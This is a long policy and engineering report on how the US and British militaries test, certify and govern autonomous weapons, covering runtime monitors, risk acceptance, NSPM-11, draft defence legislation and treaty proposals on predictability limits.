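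The Department of Defense's later guidebook, on autonomous systems, recommends that an assurance case record possible defeaters. It cautions that calculating how much confidence the finished case justifies can be difficult. It also lists ethics among the problems that runtime assurance addresses, because a monitor can enforce limits and prevent harmful actions. A monitor can enforce a geofence this way, but not the law-of-war requirement that an attack be proportionate.

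The autonomous systems guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline for judging a machine, but the AI guidebook warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous. Suppose a drone finds 92 percent of hidden vehicles, an average soldier finds 90 percent and the best soldier finds 97 percent. The drone passes if it is compared with the average soldier but fails if it is compared with the best. Testers need to choose the comparison before they see the results, or a programme manager could pick whichever one the drone passes.

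One recommendation is task-based certification, which resembles the way people earn licences. Officials might first approve a drone to fly a route, then to search for vehicles, and only later to attack them. The Department of Defense recommends withholding certificates for tasks where there is too little evidence that the system can be trusted. It also says this method allows "incremental fielding", so a drone that isn't ready to attack could enter service as a scout.

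Developmental testers also expect some testing to continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. A driverless taxi can send its records to its owner after every trip, but a munition destroys its records when it explodes, and jamming may have cut its radio link before then. The military may therefore learn little from attacks, even though they would provide the most realistic evidence.

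The test frameworks from the Chief Digital and AI Office cover the model, its integration with the machine, its use by people and its performance in operations. Each kind of test can reveal a problem that the others miss. An image-recognition model might identify a tank correctly on a laboratory computer but run too slowly on a drone. If it runs fast enough, the display might still confuse the operator. The drone and operator might also work well together until an enemy jams their link.

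### Who may accept a risk?

Pentagon programmes use MIL-STD-882E to decide whether to accept the hazards that remain after all this testing. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) describes the standard as a general method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Engineers eliminate a hazard if they can and otherwise reduce its risk.

Military testers grade each hazard, such as a brake fault in a driverless army truck that could kill someone, by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is during the life of one item. The grade determines how senior the person who accepts the risk must be.

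| Chance during one truck's life | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | High | The armed service's top acquisition official |
| 1 in 5,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| 1 in 2 million | Medium | The programme manager |

For high and serious risks, a representative of the truck's future users must also agree. The risk of a fatal accident is classed as serious if its probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so the same executive may accept risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

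Software needs a different method, because engineers can rarely calculate how often it will fail. They consider how much control the software has and how much harm a failure could cause, then choose how thoroughly to check it. If a neural network alone controlled the truck's brakes, the strictest level of checking would apply. Engineers would have to analyse the code as well as the requirements and design, although code analysis is of little use on a neural network. An independent monitor that caught each kind of dangerous command could move the network to the next level down, which doesn't require code analysis. The monitor would then need the strictest checks. This gives programme managers a reason to use runtime assurance even where no rule requires it.

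If the engineers still can't complete the required checks, a sufficiently senior military official may accept the risk. Costello and Adams (2023) point out in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* that civil aviation has no such option. Software that doesn't meet the required level of assurance can prevent a civil aircraft from being certified. The military rule is more flexible and makes a named person responsible. Whether it restrains anyone depends on how often officials refuse to accept the risk.

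The current version of the MIL-STD-882E safety standard dates from 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the 2023 change fulfilled part of the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. Programmes must also assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes, a guide to Pentagon purchasing. But the standard deals with accidents, so it does not protect civilians whom a commander decides to attack.

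A larger revision could bring in more civilian practice. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was preparing to ask civilian standards bodies whether they could meet its needs. The group could recommend revising the standard, replacing parts of it with civilian standards, or cancelling it. No successor appears to be public yet.

Some engineers already combine civilian and military safety standards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how a military project can use the car industry's safety standard to fill in details that the Pentagon's standard leaves open. The paper is clear evidence that military engineers can use a civilian standard, but it doesn't show that a particular weapon has been built with one.

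### Refuelling without a pilot's judgment

Airworthiness authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly for its intended mission. Their rules usually assume that a person is responsible for the aircraft and that its software always gives the same output for the same input. In June 2021, US Navy specialists held a two-day meeting to discuss what to do when neither assumption is true. The Air Force, Army, NASA, FAA, manufacturers and universities also took part.

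In one hypothetical example, an uncrewed aircraft takes fuel from a tanker. The tanker trails a hose ending in a basket called a drogue, and the receiving aircraft has to push a probe into the basket. A pilot normally watches the drogue move, judges the approach and backs away if it looks wrong. In the example, a neural network finds the drogue with a camera, and nobody supervises it.

Uncrewed aircraft had already tried aerial refuelling in 2006 and 2015, but under interim clearances that required extra precautions and weren't meant for general use. The group wanted a route to permanent clearance. Its proposal, as Costello and Adams describe it, was a "corridor of autonomy", a volume of air behind the tanker in which the network may guide the aircraft:

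1. Conventional software uses satellite positioning to bring the aircraft to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.
2. The network takes over and guides the probe into the drogue, but only if the drogue is inside the corridor.
3. The aircraft moves forward about ten more feet, which allows the fuel to flow.
4. When it has enough fuel, the aircraft backs out and continues its mission.

A monitor based on ASTM's F3269 keeps the aircraft inside the corridor, and a separate keep-out zone surrounds the tanker. This approach suits airworthiness officials because they already approve aircraft for a range of speeds and altitudes. They would similarly approve a range of positions in which the network can make decisions, without having to prove that each decision was right.

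The size of the corridor limits how fast the aircraft can approach without the monitor intervening. Suppose the front boundary is five feet beyond the refuelling position, and the monitor takes half a second to react before slowing the aircraft at 2.5 feet per second squared. An aircraft closing at five feet per second travels 2.5 feet during the delay and needs another 5 feet to stop. The monitor must therefore act 7.5 feet before the boundary, which is 2.5 feet before the aircraft reaches the refuelling position. At three feet per second, the aircraft needs only 3.3 feet in total, so it can reach the refuelling position without an intervention. A longer corridor would allow a faster approach but would also let the aircraft get closer to the tanker.

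The corridor replaces only part of the pilot's judgment. A network that misjudges the drogue could still miss or damage it while staying inside the boundary. The monitor also needs a source of position data independent of the flight controls. The group therefore also recommended ordinary safety analysis and European civil guidance on assuring the data and training behind a neural network.

A Pentagon-wide working group on airworthiness endorsed the results and was trying to agree on changes to official guidance. The proposal gives the Navy a plausible way to certify a task that, unlike a decision to attack, has clear physical boundaries.

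### A missile monitor on a crewed aircraft

Testers can also use a monitor to protect the test itself. The Department of Defense recommends this because it lets testers try more dangerous situations, as they did with the X-62A. But if a monitor intervened in 20 of 100 runs, officials should treat those 20 as possible accidents unless the fielded version will have the same monitor.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, partly because a crash doesn't put a crew at risk. This could make tests cheaper, though an armed machine that goes out of control can still kill people nearby.

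On 13 September 2025, the Navy tested a missile's flight termination monitor by flying it across virtual boundaries. The team used a crewed NASA aircraft in place of the missile, which meant they could recover the equipment and repeat the test. They connected the monitor to the aircraft so as to reproduce the data it would receive inside a missile.

Agte and colleagues report that the monitor passed all its tests. Ground receivers captured over 99.99 percent of the data it sent by radio, and the few gaps came when the aircraft banked and blocked its own antenna.

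The flight is good evidence that the rules, software and radio work together, but weaker evidence about a real missile. Agte and colleagues don't say how many times the aircraft crossed a boundary, and even 100 crossings without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 3 percent. A missile would also travel further before the system responded. If the response took half a second, an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second would go 75 metres past the boundary, while a missile at 1,000 metres per second would go 500. Engineers could allow for this by moving the boundary inwards, but they would need to measure the delay under missile conditions. The vibration and acceleration inside a missile would also be different.

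The team deliberately kept this test separate from any missile programme. If a new safety system fails during a missile's own tests, the failure can delay the whole programme, so managers tend to choose older equipment. A separate flight lets engineers find faults and try again without that risk. Missile programmes may then adopt better safety equipment sooner, but each one still has to show that the equipment works in its own missile.

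### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Like the American documents, they cover a system from design to withdrawal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. MIL-STD-882E also requires more senior approval for greater risks, but the British scale includes ethical risk as well as the risk of accidents.

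Another British defence standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to make a safety case, whereas the Pentagon's guidebook only recommends an assurance case. A British reviewer should therefore have a single argument to challenge, while an American one may have to piece it together from test reports and risk assessments. A required safety case can still be poor, as it was for the Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006.

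## Do the requirements hold when a government wants weapons quickly?

Replicator gave the Pentagon an early chance to test the new version of Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the plan in August 2023, seven months after the new version came out. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, whereas major weapons programmes often take a decade or more. Hicks wanted the drones to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

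By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones rather than thousands, according to press reports. Officials kept some models secret. Those they named included the Switchblade 600 munition and two small reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100. Because a person chose the target for early versions of the Switchblade, it probably counted as semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. The Directive doesn't cover unarmed reconnaissance drones. The publicly known part of Replicator could therefore go ahead without the Directive's most demanding check and still break no rule.

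The review does not seem to have caused the shortfall either. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the drones were unreliable, that others were too expensive or slow to build in large numbers, and that officials struggled to find software to control many makes of drone together. More safety assurance might have helped. In a Navy test of drone boats off California in 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into it, Reuters reported. Collision monitors are meant to prevent such accidents, which delay a hurried programme as well as damaging its equipment.

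The Pentagon passed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

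Whether Hegseth's comparison is right depends on what the system does. If a program that drafts supply orders makes mistakes, a clerk can correct them, and waiting a year for a better version could easily do more harm than the mistakes. The quoted sentence also covers programs that pick targets, which can kill the wrong people before anyone notices the error.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fielding AI and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The Directive is Pentagon policy, not law, but it has its own waiver clause, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any part of it.

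Congress had chosen a slower timetable. In the defence act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to form a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The framework is due in June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the act excludes systems still in research or testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting program used by a single drone unit could easily fall below the threshold, although the Directive would still apply if the program were part of a weapon.

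### Cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major programmes, to shrink from about 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that a review had found the office was doing redundant work that the law didn't require.

The office's funding may also shrink. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut it by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but Congress decides how much the office receives.

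These cuts leave fewer people outside the service that wants a weapon to question how it was tested. Somebody has to ask, for example, whether 30,000 test pictures came from only 300 films. If the office had 200 programmes to oversee, going from 94 people to 46 would raise each person's load from about two programmes to more than four, with half as much time for each. The cuts don't mean that the military will run half as many tests, because the armed services' own test agencies carry out most of the work. The Pentagon has also continued to publish advice for testers, including its guidebook on autonomous systems, which came out four months after the staff cut.

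### NSPM-11

President Donald Trump signed a broader order on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration, which Trump accused of slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The policy has four pillars:

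- **Adoption.** Agencies must find uses for AI, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build or customise their own where commercial products aren't secure or suitable enough.
- **Assurance.** They must make sure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates within the law. They must also test it rigorously.
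- **Accountability.** Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for lawful use. Nobody may use the AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech.

The memorandum defines each of the four properties under assurance. The table applies them to an imaginary drone that hunts tanks.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | A question for the drone's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. | Does it recognise uncovered tanks in daylight on every flight? |
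| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. | How does it perform when the tanks are under nets and the enemy is jamming GPS? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. | If a commander tells it to ignore tanks and look for rocket launchers, does it do so? |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when needed. | Can an operator see that it is chasing a tractor, and call it off? |

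NSPM-11 is stricter than civilian practice in one respect. The safety case for the hospital shuttle covers only its operational design domain, so its developers don't have to show how it drives in snow. NSPM-11 also calls for robustness outside the intended conditions, which makes sense when an enemy can change them. But the memorandum doesn't specify how well a system must perform outside those conditions, and testers can't list every condition that a designer failed to foresee.

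Controllability is hard to reconcile with some existing weapons. The 2023 Directive allows a missile that nobody can override after launch, provided people exercised enough judgment beforehand. A literal reading of the definition of controllability would exclude this missile, because nobody can correct it in flight. Officials could also read the definition more loosely and count limits set before launch as control. The revised Directive would be the natural place to settle which reading applies.

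Steerability is independent of whether the objectives are good. A perfectly steerable drone would carry out an unlawful order as reliably as a lawful one, so ruling out unlawful orders depends on the memorandum's separate requirement of lawful use.

The White House also uses "assurance" to mean what safety engineers would usually call security of supply. Contracts or other arrangements must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. It protects troops from losing a tool during a mission, but it could also delay repairs, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in its target classifier would need approval before sending out a corrected version.

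Safety research is part of the memorandum's plan for faster adoption. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research and development on all four properties to meet mission requirements. A university group researching how to make neural networks more robust would therefore be doing work that the government requested in a memorandum meant to speed up military adoption of AI.

### Which deliverables have appeared?

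NSPM-11 set two main deadlines, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026.

| Due | What officials had to produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September (90 days) | A revised Directive 3000.09, to be reviewed every year |
| | A policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| | A classified annex |
| | A plan for access to computing, including a test range for AI |
| 3 October (120 days) | Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
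| | A joint strategy for managing and assuring AI risks |
| | Faster procedures for buying models from several suppliers |
| | A training curriculum for staff who use AI |

The revised Directive does not appear to be public as of early December, three months after its deadline. It is harder to tell what has happened to the rest. The annex is secret by design. Officials had to submit the test methods to two White House advisers for review before any publication "where appropriate", so the methods may exist even if outsiders never see them. The test range depends on funding from Congress.

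The memorandum called for faster buying procedures by October 2026, eight months before the assessment framework that Congress ordered is due. If both arrive on time, the Pentagon will buy models under the new procedures during those months without the standard framework for judging them. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the two.

Early reactions to the memorandum differed. The American privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policy itself. He also thought updating the Directive made sense, though everything would depend on what the update contained.

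### The 2027 defence bill

While the Pentagon worked on its revision, senators tried to put much of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, on 10 June. The Arms Control Association traces most of the draft's language on autonomy to a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the main text.

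The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would also require that:

- human operators can supervise the weapon, and can intervene or end its operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the weapon gives its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- the military keeps records of the data and logic used to select targets;
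- the weapon passes set criteria for verification, validation and testing.

Investigators could use records of target selection to determine whether a strike had used AI. The other rules follow familiar engineering practice, but they would be difficult to apply to some weapons. For example, operators can't manually control a munition that attacks after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Engineers could give it a timer that ends the attack, but lawyers would have to decide whether this was enough.

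The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one flight in 1,000 ends in an unintended engagement and one in 100 ends in a near miss, such as an operator stopping an attack on a tractor at the last moment. After 300 flights, there is a 74 percent chance that no unintended engagement has happened, so the drone may look safe. But there is a 95 percent chance of at least one near miss. Officials could use reports of near misses to find the fault before it kills anyone, provided that units report honestly and are not punished for doing so.

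The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The only outright ban that the Arms Control Association describes covers decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, and the committee didn't adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft also gives the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds, the new duty of checking that weapons work against enemies who adapt.

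According to ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the House of Representatives' draft updated policies on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control.

Neither version seems to have become law by early December, and the reasons had little to do with autonomy. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the three-fifths majority needed (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Democrats blocked the bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in defence spending, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026). The House passed its own version that month, 216 to 212, largely along party lines, after Republican leaders arranged to merge it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility (Breaking Defense, *House passes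 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

Late bills are common. Since the 1977 fiscal year, defence acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year starts, which would be mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and members would have to start again. Until a bill becomes law, the senior review remains a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can change.

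### Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. He argued that rushed changes to the Directive could endanger American troops and foreign civilians (Sen. Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire from both weapons and programs that recommend targets. He also asked which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any such staff of its own.

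Gallego's most original argument concerned military bases abroad. American forces need permission to use other countries' territory and airspace. An enemy who used a decoy to trick a hastily fielded drone into killing civilians in a host country might lead its government to withdraw that permission. That would help the enemy more than shooting down the drone. If Gallego is right, poor assurance is also a military weakness, and even a commander who cared only about winning should want adversarial testing.

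Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. It is unclear whether the Pentagon replied.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising to field drones faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. Its planners intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

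The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry and the rest of the armed forces. The mission statement Vincent quotes mentions neither testing nor safety, but this is weak evidence of neglect, since mission statements are short and the Directive would apply to the command's weapons anyway. It matters more that the command's planners want authority over purchases and other powers that normally belong to an armed service. They intend to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December.

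Such powers could weaken the independence of operational testers. If the new command could buy drones, decide how to use them and oversee their testing, the officer under pressure to field them would be in charge of the people looking for faults. Congress could prevent this by keeping the testers separate. A permanent command of this kind requires a new law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

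Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has also tried to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, in guidance he reissued in corrected form in November. Some of these weapons were already exempt from senior review.

### Joint requirements or shrinking checks?

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as an attempt to have both speed and safeguards. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he argues that a government that depends on AI it can't build itself has to learn how to check it. The Biden administration sent advanced models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance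 a condition of the contract.

Some evidence supports this view. The White House defined robustness, ordered standard test methods and made research on control a priority, which it had no need to do if it simply wanted to remove safeguards. Republican senators accepted a text that would put the senior review into law. Wanting both also makes practical sense, because commanders soon stop using drones that crash or attack their own side.

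The less favourable reading is that the assurance requirements remain on paper while the Pentagon has less capacity to check that they are met. Horowitz comes close to this when he calls the gap between the memorandum's words and people's confidence in their implementation its "central credibility problem". The Pentagon had already cut the test office's staff when Trump signed NSPM-11, and had requested the cut to the office's budget two months before the signing. Hegseth had described testing as a possible obstacle and openly accepted more risk in return for speed.

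The evidence so far supports the less favourable reading more strongly. The support for joint requirements consists mostly of orders and drafts, whereas independent staff have already been cut. Nguyen himself accepts that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. But the cuts are evidence about the capacity to check weapons, and nobody outside the government knows whether the checks on a particular weapon have become worse. A smaller office could concentrate on the most dangerous programmes, and better automated tools might let fewer people examine more data.

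Several kinds of public evidence could change this assessment.

| Evidence to look for | If speed and assurance are joint requirements | If the capacity to check is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| The revised Directive | It keeps the senior review and realistic tests, and sets clearer thresholds. | It widens the exemptions or makes tests optional. |
| The test office's final budget and staff | Congress or the Pentagon restores them as the number of autonomous weapons grows. | They stay low while the workload rises. |
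| The new test methods and test range | Officials publish at least an outline, and the range opens with its own staff. | The methods stay on paper, or Congress never funds the range. |
| Senior reviews | Yearly totals show some refusals, delays or demands for changes. | Nearly every weapon passes quickly or receives a waiver. |
| Incident reports | Near misses lead to documented changes in weapons or training. | No repository exists, or units rarely report to it. |
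| The Autonomous Warfare Command | Its testers answer to someone outside the command. | Its commander controls both fielding and testing. |

Some of these figures would be easy to misread. A year without waivers might mean that officials took the review seriously, that no weapon needed it, or that the review had become so quick that nobody bothered to avoid it. A high approval rate is ambiguous because programme managers may fix or abandon weak designs before they apply. The most useful figure would be the number of weapons that officials sent back for more testing, and what those tests found. The Pentagon could publish these totals without naming any weapons.

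## What is the evidence that assurance builds restraint?

If the Pentagon published how many weapons its senior officials had sent back for more testing, outsiders could check whether safety evidence restrains anyone. Without such figures, they have to examine the argument for restraint in parts. It has four steps:

1. Commanders don't want weapons whose behaviour they can't predict.
2. Testing shows which weapons are unpredictable.
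3. Officials limit or refuse those weapons.
4. Shared test standards spread the practice to other states.

The argument depends little on goodwill, because commanders want weapons that work, but it can fail at any step. Testers may find a fault that officials ignore, or one country may refuse a weapon that its rivals build.

### Do commanders avoid unpredictable weapons?

In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly several hundred kilometres and then search the sea for a ship to attack. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. A retired naval officer told Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 Directive, that commanders lacked confidence in what the missile would find when it arrived (*Army of None*, 2018). A missile flying at 880 km/h takes about 27 minutes to cover 400 kilometres, and in that time a ship travelling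 at 30 knots can move 25 kilometres. A merchant ship might by then be closer to the expected position than the target. Because the commanders' doubt was about which ships the missile would find, better tests of the missile alone would not have removed it.

Britain's experience with Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, shows that the air force's willingness to use autonomous targeting depended on the setting. The original version could search for armoured vehicles by radar after launch. In Afghanistan, where there were no enemy tanks and civilians were common, British rules required a person to identify each target, so the Royal Air Force bought a laser-guided version that let the crew choose. In 2011 it accepted autonomous targeting in Libya, where it fired a salvo of the original missiles at armoured vehicles grouped together in the open desert.

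Landmines are evidence against the first step. Engineers know exactly what sets off a mine, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Armies laid them for decades anyway, partly because their own troops could stay out of the minefield. The main restraint came from a public campaign and a 1997 treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. Commanders therefore have a stronger reason to avoid weapons that may hit their own side than weapons that endanger only foreign civilians.

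### What testing can reveal

Governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva included the second step in a draft agreement. *Rolling text* (2025), written by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS, says states should make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through measures such as "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments."

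Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, doubts that this can work for complex weapons. *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the negotiators, argues that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Many neural networks are deterministic once their training stops, so determinism isn't quite the right dividing line. They are hard to test because there are so many possible inputs, and a small change in one may produce a different output.

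Testing can still expose serious weaknesses in learned systems. The vehicle detector that Stein and colleagues trained did so much worse on camouflaged vehicles that a careful buyer would have reason to hesitate. A good result is less informative, because a weapon that passes all 30 trials could still fail about one time in ten, and an enemy can look for conditions the testers missed.

Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. A lack of evidence is enough to stop a weapon if a programme manager must show that it is predictable, but not if critics must show that it is unpredictable. Stop Killer Robots would treat missing evidence as a reason to stop a complex weapon, since it believes that many such weapons could never be under meaningful human control. A government in a hurry might approve the same weapon on the same test results.

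### When a bad result changes a decision

Few cases are public in which failed or missing assurance stopped, delayed or narrowed an autonomous weapon, and the best-known ones are imperfect examples.

After a drone-boat collision during a test off California in 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, Reuters reported. The test failure delayed a purchase, but the trouble was with steering and communication, so the case provides little evidence of how officials would treat a boat that steered well and chose the wrong target.

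An older case is SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. A soldier controlled it remotely, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon. In 2008 an Army official said that a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to, and the robots saw little use. According to Popular Mechanics, the manufacturer replied that the unwanted movements had happened in earlier tests and that it had fixed the causes. If so, the testing worked as intended, but the robot's reputation still suffered.

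People may know about a fault and not fix it, as happened with the Patriot air-defence system. Pressure to restrict the system's automation came only after Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system and recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also found that equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.

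Secrecy makes it impossible to count every case. Officials may have quietly stopped many weapons early, since a cancelled prototype usually attracts less attention than a missile launch. They may also have approved weapons that tested poorly.

### How test results enter a weapons review

A weapons review is a more formal point at which evidence could restrain a government. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances".

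To answer that, lawyers need test results as well as a description of the weapon, because they have to know whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Suppose testers find that a tank-hunting drone wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles on open ground, but 1 in 100 near farms, where it mistakes machinery for armour. The lawyers could approve the drone for open ground only and have that restriction written into its operating rules. If nobody had tested it near farms, they could impose the same restriction because of the missing evidence.

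Rejecting a weapon outright is harder to justify because almost any weapon has some lawful use. Even a poor classifier might be acceptable over an empty desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. A review is therefore more likely to restrict a weapon's use than to ban it, and the restrictions work only if commanders follow them.

Reviewers also need the evidence early. In a note for a March 2026 event (published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office), the Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes procurement as the stage when legal reviews and assurance take place. A lawyer who sees the drone before the army signs a contract can ask for a test near farms. Once the army has bought 10,000 drones, acting on a bad result is much more expensive.

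The duty has gaps. The United States and Türkiye are among the states that haven't joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or submit them to an outside body. The Geneva draft encourages states to share their review practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. The draft also calls for reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove the word "significant", because the government that made the change would decide whether it was significant.

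Some states guard their evidence firmly. In a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate says that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. She adds that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A foreign government may therefore learn that a review took place without learning what the reviewers saw.

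### The limits that the ICRC wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a treaty with firmer rules. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would allow others only within limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC urged negotiators to keep the draft's prohibitions and not to weaken its definition of the weapons, because everything that follows rests on that definition (ICRC, 2026).

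The ICRC would let the permitted weapons target only objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a school bus carrying ammunition does not, even if soldiers could lawfully attack it at that moment. The rule excludes some lawful attacks because sensors can't detect when a civilian object's use has made it a lawful target.

The ban on unpredictable weapons connects testing to law more directly than any other proposal. The December draft would similarly prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A commander could hardly claim to anticipate the effects of a weapon that nobody had tested in similar conditions. But neither text sets a numerical threshold for predictability. One government could call a weapon predictable because its testers have measured a 1 percent rate of mistaken attacks, while another could call the same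 weapon unpredictable because nobody knows which attacks will be mistaken.

Engineers could build most of the other limits with methods already in use. The table covers the main measures in the December draft.

| Limit | How engineers could enforce it | How testers could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The weapon stays locked unless the classifier reports a permitted type. | Trials with hidden test pictures, real vehicles and decoys | The classifier may be wrong. |
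| Place | A monitor compares the target's position with a geofence. | Verification of the monitor, then flights across virtual boundaries | An enemy may jam or falsify GPS. |
| Duration | A separate timer disarms the warhead. | Conventional tests of the timer | The situation may change before time runs out. |
| Number of attacks | A counter locks the weapon after the last permitted attack. | Proof that no sequence of states bypasses the counter | Drones that share a total may lose contact with one another. |
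| No changes to the mission without a person | The onboard software can read the mission file but can't alter it. | Attempts by security testers to change the file | An enemy may steal the means of authorising a new one. |
| Deactivation | An operator sends a stop command, and the timer acts if the link fails. | Trials with and without jamming | The weapon may attack before the timer acts. |

Limiting where and when a weapon operates reduces harm even when engineers can't improve its classifier. Suppose a group of drones watches 100 square kilometres for an hour, during which 400 civilian vehicles and four tanks pass. With the 99 percent classifier from the earlier road example, the drones would wrongly flag about four civilian vehicles. If commanders cut both the area and the time to a quarter, and traffic is evenly spread, only 25 civilian vehicles pass, and the drones would wrongly flag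 an average of one every four missions.

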